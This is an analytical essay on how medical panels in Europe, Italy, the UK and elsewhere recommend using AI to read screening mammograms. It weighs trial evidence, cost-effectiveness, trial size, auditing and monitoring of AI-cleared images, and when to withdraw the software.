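Press accounts describe the third suggestion as adding AI after a positive human opinion, which is odd because AI used that way could not find cancers in women whom the radiologists had cleared. The accounts also say the suggestion comes from the European guidelines, so it is most likely the European recommendation for double reading supported by AI.

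The Italian panel's method allowed it to add its own suggestion on triage. *Italian guidelines for age range and test interval in breast cancer screening* (2024), an earlier part of the same project, explains that the panel can adopt a European recommendation unchanged, adapt it to Italy or develop a new one. On AI, the panel combined two European answers with its own answer to a question the European panel had not asked.

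| Use of AI | European guidelines | Italian guideline |
|---|---|---|
| AI supports two human readers | For | For |
| One human reader with AI instead of two human readers | Against | Against |
| AI chooses between one and two human readers | No recommendation | For |
| AI clears some mammograms with no human reader | No recommendation | No recommendation |

The Italian societies issued their guideline before the final MASAI results came out. I3P's *Breast screening* (2026), from a start-up incubator, dates the guideline to the end of 2025, and Il Fatto Quotidiano carried the announcement on 20 January, 11 days before the final paper. The MASAI researchers had already published their results on cancer detection and workload, but not those on interval cancers. The Italian panel was willing to suggest fewer human readings before it could know whether the trial would meet its main test. The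 final results have since made that decision look safer.

It may seem inconsistent to let AI send most women's mammograms to a single radiologist but not let it replace the second radiologist, because in both cases one radiologist reads most mammograms and several people look at the suspicious ones. In MASAI, about 7% of examinations had two readers. In ScreenTrustCAD, pairing one radiologist with AI would have sent about 9% of women to a discussion between two radiologists.

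According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening*, the societies' stated reason for distinguishing triage from replacing a reader is that the technology is safe and effective but can't yet guarantee such widespread use. It's hard to see why that would count against replacement but not triage, since both use AI on every woman. A better reason is that MASAI randomly assigned women to AI triage, while the main studies of replacing a reader compared verdicts on the same women or used past images.

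### The UK, Germany and the Nordic countries

The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers in the four UK countries. The cover sheet to the committee's *The use of AI for mammographic image analysis in breast cancer screening* records the responses to an evidence review that found the research too weak to justify bringing AI into the screening programme. Kheiron Medical Technologies, which sells breast screening AI, was among the respondents. Two organisations agreed with the review's conclusions, and the others did not say directly whether they agreed.

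The UK National Screening Committee's *Guidance on evaluating AI for use in breast screening* (2022) warns that adopting the wrong AI systems could increase the harms of screening. The UK has since funded EDITH, a trial to find the best role for AI, at a cost of £11 million and across 30 sites, according to ESMO Daily Reporter's *Will AI reshape breast cancer screening?* The committee's published position is therefore closer to delaying adoption than to concluding that AI reads mammograms poorly.

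Many Swedish regions have begun using the MASAI method ahead of national guidance. The European Commission's *European breast cancer guidelines*, a page last updated in April 2026, lists the National Board of Health and Welfare's adaptation of the European guidelines as still in progress. Swedish authorities had considered a similar question before. In *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), one of whom worked at the state body that assesses health technology, asked whether one radiologist with the older detection software was at least as accurate as two radiologists. They found too little evidence to tell.

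The Commission's page also lists a 2023 quality manual by the Cancer Registry of Norway as an adaptation of the European guidelines. Denmark has used AI-assisted reading in screening, as described earlier, but a programme's use of AI is not a graded recommendation from a national panel.

Researchers are among those pressing for change in Germany. Alexander Katalinic, one of the researchers behind PRAIM, told AuntMinnieEurope that MASAI and PRAIM justify ending double reading by humans when programmes use AI. He would start by having one radiologist, instead of two, read the images that the software labels normal. Germany is extending the age range for screening, so its radiologists will have more images to read. Katalinic knows the data well, but he is judging his own study, and PRAIM didn't test single reading.

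### What position statements add

Medical societies also publish position statements, which set out principles but may not compare one specific option with another. These statements mostly keep AI in a supporting role. In their recommendations for the European Society of Breast Imaging, Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues describe AI as a "non-obligatory aid to radiologists for image interpretation" and say that radiologists may always overrule its findings. They accept that AI makes mammography screening more accurate and efficient but want data on long-term outcomes.

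This position rules out any duty to follow the AI and assumes that a radiologist interprets the image. It doesn't show that radiologists improve the result when they overrule the AI, and in the experiments described earlier, clinicians often made the result worse.

The 2024 joint statement by Brady and colleagues, issued by societies in the United States, Canada, Europe, and Australia and New Zealand, covers radiology as a whole. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Global societies issue statement on use of radiology AI*, it addresses the practical problems and ethical issues of bringing AI into the field and is intended for developers, regulators and buyers. A hospital can use it to decide how to test and monitor a product, but not how many people should read a mammogram.

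The Italian Society of Internal Medicine takes a similar view in its own field. In *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, Balsano, Cabitza and colleagues (2025) treat AI as support for clinical practice and leave the decision to the clinician. Internists have a broader task than screening readers. They combine a patient's history, examination and test results and then choose a treatment, so their reasons for keeping the doctor in charge don't transfer directly to deciding whether to recall a woman.

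*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which considers the final MASAI results, is more favourable. It argues that the type of extra cancers in the AI group suggests a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That is a reasonable hope, but many of those cancers were of the slowest-growing grade.

A recommendation for AI may also concern predicting cancer rather than detecting it. The 2026 guideline of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American alliance of cancer centres, supports using AI on routine mammograms to estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years. According to Radiology Business' *New guidelines recommend AI-based breast cancer risk assessments*, women with a risk of at least 1.7% should be considered for further measures. This recommendation does not support letting AI decide whether a woman has cancer now.

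### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the panels asked different questions. The European panel asked about one reader with AI and two readers with AI, while the Italian panel also asked about using one reader for some mammograms and two for others. A programme could adopt the Italian suggestion on triage without contradicting the European text, unless it takes the European suggestion against AI-supported single reading to cover every woman whose mammogram has only one reader. For its recommendation on tuberculosis, the World Health Organization compared software with human readers who were often scarce or poorly trained.

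The bodies also looked at different evidence. The European and British reviews came before MASAI's first results, and the Italian guideline came between its early and final results. The European text is therefore not evidence that experts found MASAI unconvincing. A panel that wants proof of fewer advanced cancers at later screens would still have to wait.

Staff shortages probably explain why Italy moved first. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* notes that several European countries lack breast radiologists. Silvia Deandrea, president of the Italian Mammography Screening Group, told Il Sole 24 Ore that many Italian regions still can't offer screening to all women aged 45 to 49 and 70 to 74, partly because they don't have enough staff.

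The European panel suggests both screening women in those two age groups and double reading their mammograms. GRADE can take feasibility into account, but the panel answers each question separately, and a region with too few radiologists may be unable to follow both recommendations. If AI triage cut readings by 44%, as in MASAI, the same radiologists could read mammograms from nearly 80% more women. For women the region would otherwise not invite, the choice is between a mammogram read by one radiologist with AI and no mammogram.

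That calculation holds only if reading time is the only obstacle to more screening. Screening more women also requires machines, radiographers and clinics for those recalled. Attendance is another obstacle. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that just over half of the more than 4 million women invited in Italy each year take part. A region that used AI only to cut staff would lose the main argument for accepting any extra risk.

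Panels can also disagree about how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more cancer. The European panel accepted about 12 for each extra cancer found by a second human reader. A panel applying the same standard to AI would view MASAI favourably, since the AI group had 76 more cancers detected and only seven more false alarms. A panel more worried about overdiagnosis would not count all 76 as benefits. The UK committee's warning about the harms of screening suggests this worry, while the European support for adding AI to two readers suggests more concern about missed cancers.

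Professional interests may also affect the recommendations. Radiologists have a financial interest in remaining necessary, though overworked ones also have reason to welcome fewer readings. Companies gain when guidelines favour their products. In February 2026, soon after the Italian guideline appeared, the Italian Mammography Screening Group and the company Health Triage announced a project to gather evidence on AI triage, according to I3P. The announcement doesn't show that the company influenced the guideline, and Italy needs local evidence. Paola Mantellini, who coordinates Italy's National Screening Observatory, has asked health professionals to measure the accuracy of these systems in their own services. But the group should let people without ties to the company judge the results.

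Under GRADE, an outside team reviews the evidence and panel members declare their interests. This limits the influence of those interests but can't remove it, because the people who know most about reading mammograms usually do it for a living. Still, professional interest can't explain the whole disagreement, because radiologists' societies were responsible for both the European insistence that AI is an optional aid and the Italian suggestion that it should determine how many radiologists read each mammogram.

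## How should a recommendation for AI alone, a human alone or both be set?

Panels that disagree about AI often don't state how many false alarms they would accept to find one more cancer, or what else radiologists could do with their time. Once a panel has written both down, it should require a human reading if the harm this prevents is greater than the good the same staff time would do elsewhere.

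### Compare every option with every other

In the earlier example, 10,000 women attend screening and 60 have cancer. Every reader, human or AI, has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the readers' errors are independent. The table shows five ways to divide the work. In the second row, a human reads only the mammograms the AI flags, and an arbiter decides when the human disagrees with the AI.

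| Who reads | Human readings | Cancers found | False recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 48 | 497 |
| AI reads all, humans check only the women it flags | 1,027 | 46.1 | 48 |
| One human alone | 10,000 | 48 | 497 |
| AI and one human read all, an arbiter settles disagreements | 10,964 | 53.8 | 72 |
| Two humans read all, an arbiter settles disagreements | 20,964 | 53.8 | 72 |

A European panel would normally compare each option with the last row. Using AI and one human then looks excellent, because it gives the same results for about half the work. But to learn whether the remaining human reading is worth having, the panel has to compare the fourth row with the first two.

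*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) shows how much the comparison matters. It simulates the lifetimes of women invited to NHS screening from the age of 50 and measures their health in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health.

| Readers | Cost per woman, against two humans | QALYs per 100,000 women, against two humans | Breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women |
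|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | – | – | 1,545 |
| One human and AI | £31 less | 19 more | 1,506 |
| Two humans and AI | £73 more | 23 more | 1,491 |
| AI alone | £160 less | 9 more | 1,535 |

Using AI with one human reader saves money and improves health compared with using two human readers. Compared with AI alone, it costs about £128 more per woman and gains only 10 QALYs per 100,000 women, or about £1.3 million per QALY. Hill and Roadevin used a limit of £20,000 per QALY, so they concluded that replacing both human readers with AI was the most cost-effective choice.

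One reason to doubt that conclusion is that the accuracy figure used for AI alone comes from ScreenTrustCAD, where two radiologists discussed every woman the AI flagged. The figure is therefore closer to the second row of the first table than to AI working without people.

The other problem is the price of a reading, which Hill and Roadevin put at £25.11. At 50 readings an hour, that is more than £1,250 an hour. The radiologist's salary in their model, £113,962, comes to about £70 an hour over a 1,600-hour year, or £1.40 a reading. They also allowed for workload, arbitration and temporary staff, but it's hard to see how those could multiply the cost by 18. If a reading cost £3, two readings would cost £6, about the same as the model's £5.91 for the AI, and most of the saving would disappear.

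Other models have produced different results. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* found that AI alone produced the largest health gain but also more false alarms and higher costs, so AI-assisted reading was better value. *Cost-effectiveness requirements for implementing artificial intelligence technology* (Vargas-Palacios, Sharma and Sagoo, 2023) found that AI could be cost-effective in place of one reader if its accuracy and price were acceptable. According to Hill and Roadevin, this earlier British model left out interval cancers.

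### When is a human reading worth the time?

Let C be the value of finding a cancer at this screen instead of later, F the harm of a false recall, and R the good that the staff time for one reading would do elsewhere. Moving from AI alone to AI and one human with arbitration takes about 10,960 readings. It finds 5.8 more cancers and avoids 425 false recalls, so it is worthwhile if:

5.8C + 425F > 10,960R

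The price of the AI doesn't appear because both options use it.

False recalls also use up staff time. A recalled woman may need more mammograms, an ultrasound and a biopsy, and according to the UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC sponsors new research into use of AI in breast screening* (2023), these assessments need a much larger workforce than reading the images. If each false recall takes half an hour of staff time, as long as 25 readings, avoiding 425 of them saves as much time as 10,625 readings. That almost offsets the time spent on the human reading, even before counting the extra cancers or the women's anxiety. If arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, as *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* assumed, the total work rises to the equivalent of about 14,800 readings, so the time saved offsets less of it.

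This seems to be a strong argument for having a human read everything, but the first table shows that it isn't. Checking only the 545 women the AI flags takes 1,027 readings and avoids 449 false recalls, at a cost of 1.9 cancers. Reading the 9,455 women the AI clears takes the other 9,940 or so readings. That finds 7.7 cancers and adds 24 false recalls. A panel deciding whether to rely blindly on the AI's all-clears therefore needs a different inequality:

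7.7C > 24F + 9,940R

If a false recall again counts as 25 readings, the human reading is worthwhile when finding a cancer earlier is worth more than about 1,370 readings, or 27 hours of a radiologist's time. This is easy to miss when the two decisions are combined, because the time saved by checking the flagged women appears to offset the time spent reading everyone else.

### Overlapping errors, sceptical arbiters and too few readers

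The answer changes if the human and the AI tend to miss the same cancers. The second row of the next table shows the earlier example of overlap, in which they disagree on 10% of the cancers and 4% of the healthy women. In the third row, their errors are independent again, but arbiters reject 76% of the cancers that only the AI flagged. That figure comes from the London study, in which the AI flagged some women whose cancers doctors found only later, and arbiters had overruled it on 76% of them.

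| | Flagged women: cancers lost by checking | Flagged women: false recalls avoided | Cleared women: cancers gained by reading | Cleared women: hours of reading per cancer gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1.9 | 449 | 7.7 | 26 |
| Overlapping errors | 0.6 | 189 | 2.4 | 80 |
| Arbiters reject most of the AI's correct flags | 7.3 | 449 | 7.7 | 26 |

When human readers miss many of the same cancers as the AI, finding each extra cancer among the women the AI clears takes three times as much reading time. A panel therefore needs to know how many cancers a human would catch among those the AI misses.

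Sceptical arbiters can cancel out most of the benefit of adding human readers. In the third row, the human readers find 7.7 cancers that the AI missed, but the arbiters reject 7.3 that it found. The programme would do nearly 11,000 readings to find 0.4 more cancers than AI alone. If the arbiters rejected more than 80% of the AI's correct flags and still accepted 80% of the human's, the programme would find fewer cancers than AI alone. The 76% rejection rate is pessimistic, since many of the London tumours may have been too small to confirm. Even so, a panel that recommends AI and a human together should ask for results after arbitration.

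These calculations cover all the women the AI clears, but the case for a human reading is weaker for those with the lowest scores. At the rate in the MASAI trial, a radiologist would need about 100 hours to find one cancer among these women. In the German PRAIM study, radiologists raised 94 false alarms for each cancer they found in the "normal" examinations. If the same happened here and each false alarm took half an hour, the total would be nearly 150 hours. MASAI's radiologists recalled far fewer women, so the total in that trial is probably closer to 100 hours.

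Whether 100 hours is too much depends on what else the radiologist would do with them. Suppose her hospital has a long backlog of scans, and 50 hours spent on it would find one equally serious cancer sooner. Then she should read the mammograms the AI clears if errors are independent (27 hours per cancer), but not if they overlap as in the table (more than 80 hours). She should leave the lowest-scoring mammograms unread. If there is no backlog and she would need 200 hours to do as much good elsewhere, she should read them all.

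A shortage of radiologists can justify leaving mammograms unread that a well-staffed service should read. It also suggests that radiologists should start with the highest-scoring mammograms and work down until reading the next one would do less good than the next task on their list. That comparison sets the cut-off, which a service can move when staffing changes.

If nobody will use the saved time for patients, R is only the money saved, and the value of C in pounds matters. In Hill and Roadevin's model, replacing one reader with AI finds 219 more cancers at screening and avoids 39 deaths per 100,000 women, or one death for every 5.6 extra cancers found. At £3 a reading, 100 hours costs £15,000, so avoiding a death would cost about £84,000 if the ratio were similar for cancers among low-scoring women, which many people would consider worth paying.

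The model's QALYs support the opposite conclusion. The 39 deaths avoided come with a gain of only 19 QALYs, about half a healthy year per death avoided, which makes each extra cancer worth about £1,700. That seems too low, even though the model discounts future health by 3.5% a year. A panel should find out why before using the figure.

### How large a trial?

No model can show how many of the cancers in unread mammograms would turn up as interval cancers. A trial could, and its size depends mostly on how large an increase it has to rule out. Suppose the control group has MASAI's rate of 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the trial has to exclude a 20% rise, or 0.352 per 1,000. If the true rates are equal, the number of women needed in each group is:

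n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

With p at 0.00176 and d at 0.000352, each group needs about 175,000 women. The 1.645 limits the chance of passing a method whose true interval cancer rate is 20% higher to 5%. The 0.84 gives an equally good method an 80% chance of passing.

This estimate is optimistic because it treats the permitted difference as a fixed number. MASAI tested the ratio of the two rates, and uncertainty in the control rate raises the required sample size to about 211,000 per group, or about 268,000 with MASAI's stricter confidence interval.

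MASAI had only 53,000 women per group, and it passed because the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers. If the two methods had been equal, a trial of that size would have had only about a one in four chance of passing. Lång and colleagues had expected 100,000 women in total to give at least 80% power, which seems to assume that AI would reduce interval cancers.

The UK's EDITH trial is about the right size. According to its registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), it will include 660,000 women, with 220,000 in each of three groups. One group gets ordinary double reading. In another, one human reads the images and then the AI checks them for cancers. In the third, the AI sends low-scoring images to one reader and high-scoring ones to two, and the highest-scoring images always go to arbitration.

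But at least one human will read every image in EDITH, so the trial can't test blind reliance. A later trial could, and its control group should use whichever method does best in EDITH. If the control group used ordinary double reading instead, a good result might only show that AI-supported reading is better than double reading, and leave open whether the last human reading still helps.

### Who sets the margin?

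MASAI's 20% margin is a judgement about how many more interval cancers to accept in return for less reading time. For every 100,000 women in the trial's final results, the AI-supported method saved about 92,000 readings, and the margin allowed up to 35 more interval cancers. That is up to one extra interval cancer for every 2,600 readings saved, or 52 hours of work. The researchers didn't expect so many, but they were prepared to call the method non-inferior even if the trial couldn't rule out a smaller increase.

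EDITH's researchers want to detect at least one extra cancer per 1,000 women, a target they took from MASAI's results, and will accept no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. A method that just met both limits would recall one extra woman with cancer and one without, or one false alarm for each extra cancer. The European panel accepted about 12 false alarms per extra cancer when it recommended a second human reader. Both groups are weighing F against C, and nothing about AI explains why their answers differ so much.

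Researchers have no special authority on that question, so patients should help answer it. The EDITH team set its recall limit with patient and public representatives, and will interview some women about why they opted out. The UK National Screening Committee's AI task group includes patients and members of the public. Women advised Kelly and colleagues on the design of their study, and two of them joined the steering committee.

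Patients can contribute most if they get a concrete choice. A panel could ask whether they would leave 10,000 low-scoring mammograms unread if that meant missing about two cancers and gave radiologists 200 hours for other patients. It should ask women who have had a false recall, women who have had an interval cancer and women who don't attend screening. It should also ask people waiting for other scans, who gain most from the 200 hours but are unlikely to be invited onto a breast screening panel.

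### Evidence in stages

A programme can start using AI in a limited role without waiting for a trial of 350,000 women. Brady and colleagues want regulators to separate advisory, semi-automated and automated systems, and to ask for more evidence and a longer record of real use as autonomy increases. For breast screening, that could mean four stages.

| Stage | Who decides about the women | What the programme learns |
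|---|---|---|
| AI reads stored local images with known outcomes | Nobody, since the screening is over | Which cancers the AI clears, on which machines and in which groups |
| AI runs silently alongside ordinary screening | Humans, without seeing its results | How many women it flags today, and how many images it can't process |
| AI supports or replaces one reader | At least one human, with arbitration | How staff react, and what happens to recalls and detection |
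| AI clears the lowest-scoring mammograms in a randomised trial | AI, for that group only | Interval cancers, and the stage at which doctors find them |

The first stage can't replace the later ones. According to *UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence* (2022), most studies of past images are biased because researchers confirm the diagnosis in different ways for different women, and tests on specially assembled image sets are biased because radiologists behave differently in a laboratory. The committee therefore wants prospective studies that report interval cancers and the types of cancer found.

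Experts disagree about which of these stages the evidence already supports. Gommers and colleagues think health services may consider adopting the MASAI method, which belongs to the third stage. Hill and Roadevin's results favour replacing both readers with AI, although they acknowledge that their model leaves out women's attendance and anxiety and any change in overdiagnosis. Brady and colleagues suspect that people will have to supervise such decisions "for some time". The British screening readers surveyed by de Vries and colleagues wanted guidance from a national body, a study on nationally representative data and independent prospective studies.

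There is a reasonable case for skipping the third stage and going straight from silent running to the fourth, since staff can't react to an AI's verdict on images they never see. But the third stage lets a programme practise running the software while a human is still looking at the images.

Local testing also has to suit the task. Brady and colleagues suggest judging a product partly by the cases where the AI finds something a radiologist would be glad to know about. That makes sense for software that advises radiologists, because they ignore software that never impresses them. For software that clears mammograms by itself, the important cases are the cancers it wrongly cleared.

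### Auditing mammograms that nobody reads

Once radiologists stop reading some images, they also stop finding the AI's mistakes in them. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* makes this point about chest X-rays in the UK, where hospitals normally check quality by comparing radiologists' reports. With autonomous software, there are no such reports to compare. The paper suggests having radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays the software classifies as normal. It adds that waiting for staff to report harm probably isn't enough, because they report few problems with medical devices.

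A random audit in breast screening has to be very large. Suppose radiologists would normally find one cancer in every 5,000 mammograms that the AI clears. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, the programme would need them to read about 45,000 cleared mammograms. At the normal rate they would expect to find nine cancers, and the programme would raise the alarm if they found 15 or more.

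Reading those 45,000 mammograms would take 900 hours. A service that leaves 20,000 mammograms a year unread by a human would need more than two years to supply that many, even if it audited every one. The English programme took 1.95 million mammograms in 2023–24. If AI alone cleared two-thirds of them, 45,000 would be about 3.5% of those left unread. The audit therefore has to be national, with every centre sending a share.

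The programme should mix the audit images into radiologists' ordinary lists, because an auditor who knows the AI has cleared an image may look less carefully, as PRAIM's radiologists may have done with examinations labelled "normal". A second AI could also read every cleared mammogram and pass the most suspicious to a human. Brady and colleagues mention comparing AI systems in this way as an early warning. The second AI would help find more cancers per hour than random sampling, but it can't replace the random sample because it would miss any cancers that both systems overlook.

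Centres can check much sooner whether the share of women the AI flags has changed. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a system for chest X-ray software that keeps a running total of the difference between expected and actual findings, adjusted for patients' age and sex. Suppose a centre expects the AI to flag 60 of every 1,000 women but it flags only 50. The total falls by 10 each time, so an alarm set to sound at a shortfall of 40 would do so after 4,000 women. This method picks up small, steady changes that would be easy to miss in monthly figures. It can't show whether the AI is flagging the right women, because the number of flags can stay the same while the AI misses more cancers and raises more false alarms.

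The FAMOS researchers also could not re-analyse one site's data, because their system kept raw data for 30 days and they extracted that site's data later. A breast screening programme would need to keep its data for years.

There is little experience of monitoring AI to build on. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, report that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, has put 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice since 2019, and they found few published accounts of how to monitor such software. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* discusses a proposal to copy the American quality rules for mammography, which require continuing checks of equipment, staff and image quality. Brady and colleagues consider continuous monitoring essential before any AI works autonomously but say that the tools for it are immature, so their position supports waiting.

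### Updates, withdrawal and review

Brady and colleagues recommend checking an AI's performance at least once a year, and again whenever the software or the X-ray equipment changes. If the software clears mammograms by itself, the old version should stay in use until the new one has passed this check. The programme should run both versions on the same images and examine every known cancer on which they differ. In the Norwegian comparison by Larsen and colleagues, 24 interval cancers no longer received the top score after an update, though the total number with that score hardly changed.

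The programme should also decide in advance what would make it stop. Otherwise, staff who have come to depend on the software will have to make that decision in the middle of a problem. Brady and colleagues want a written plan that covers who must be told and how the department will work while it investigates. The conditions might look like this:

| Warning sign | How soon it appears | Response |
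|---|---|---|
| The AI's flag rate crosses its limit | Days or weeks | A human reads every mammogram from the affected machines |
| A new version clears known cancers that the old one flagged | Before launch | Keep the old version |
| The national audit finds 15 or more cancers in 45,000 cleared mammograms | Months | A human reads every mammogram until someone finds the cause |
| Interval cancers rise by more than the agreed margin | Two or three years | Withdraw permission to leave mammograms unread |

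The plan works only if a programme has enough readers to carry it out. Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, the half assigned to ordinary double reading needed about 83,000 readings. The half in the AI group would have needed about 16,000 if the low-scoring mammograms had gone unread. A programme that had cut its staff to match would need five times as many readings as soon as it switched the AI off. Going back to one human reading per woman, with two for the highest scores, would still take nearly three times as many, and the programme couldn't tell which women needed two without the AI's scores. A panel that permits unread mammograms should therefore say how many readers a programme has to keep.

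Finally, a recommendation needs a review date. Without one, it can stay in place after its evidence is out of date, as the European advice on AI seems to have done. Panels could schedule reviews around the two sets of results expected from EDITH. ISRCTN lists the trial as recruiting, and enrolment should end in November 2028. The researchers will publish detection and recall rates first. The interval cancer results need about three more years of follow-up, so they can't be complete before late 2031.

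A panel that lets programmes leave some mammograms unread by a human could also make that permission lapse after three years unless the panel renews it. Programmes would then have to produce their audit and interval cancer figures to keep it.
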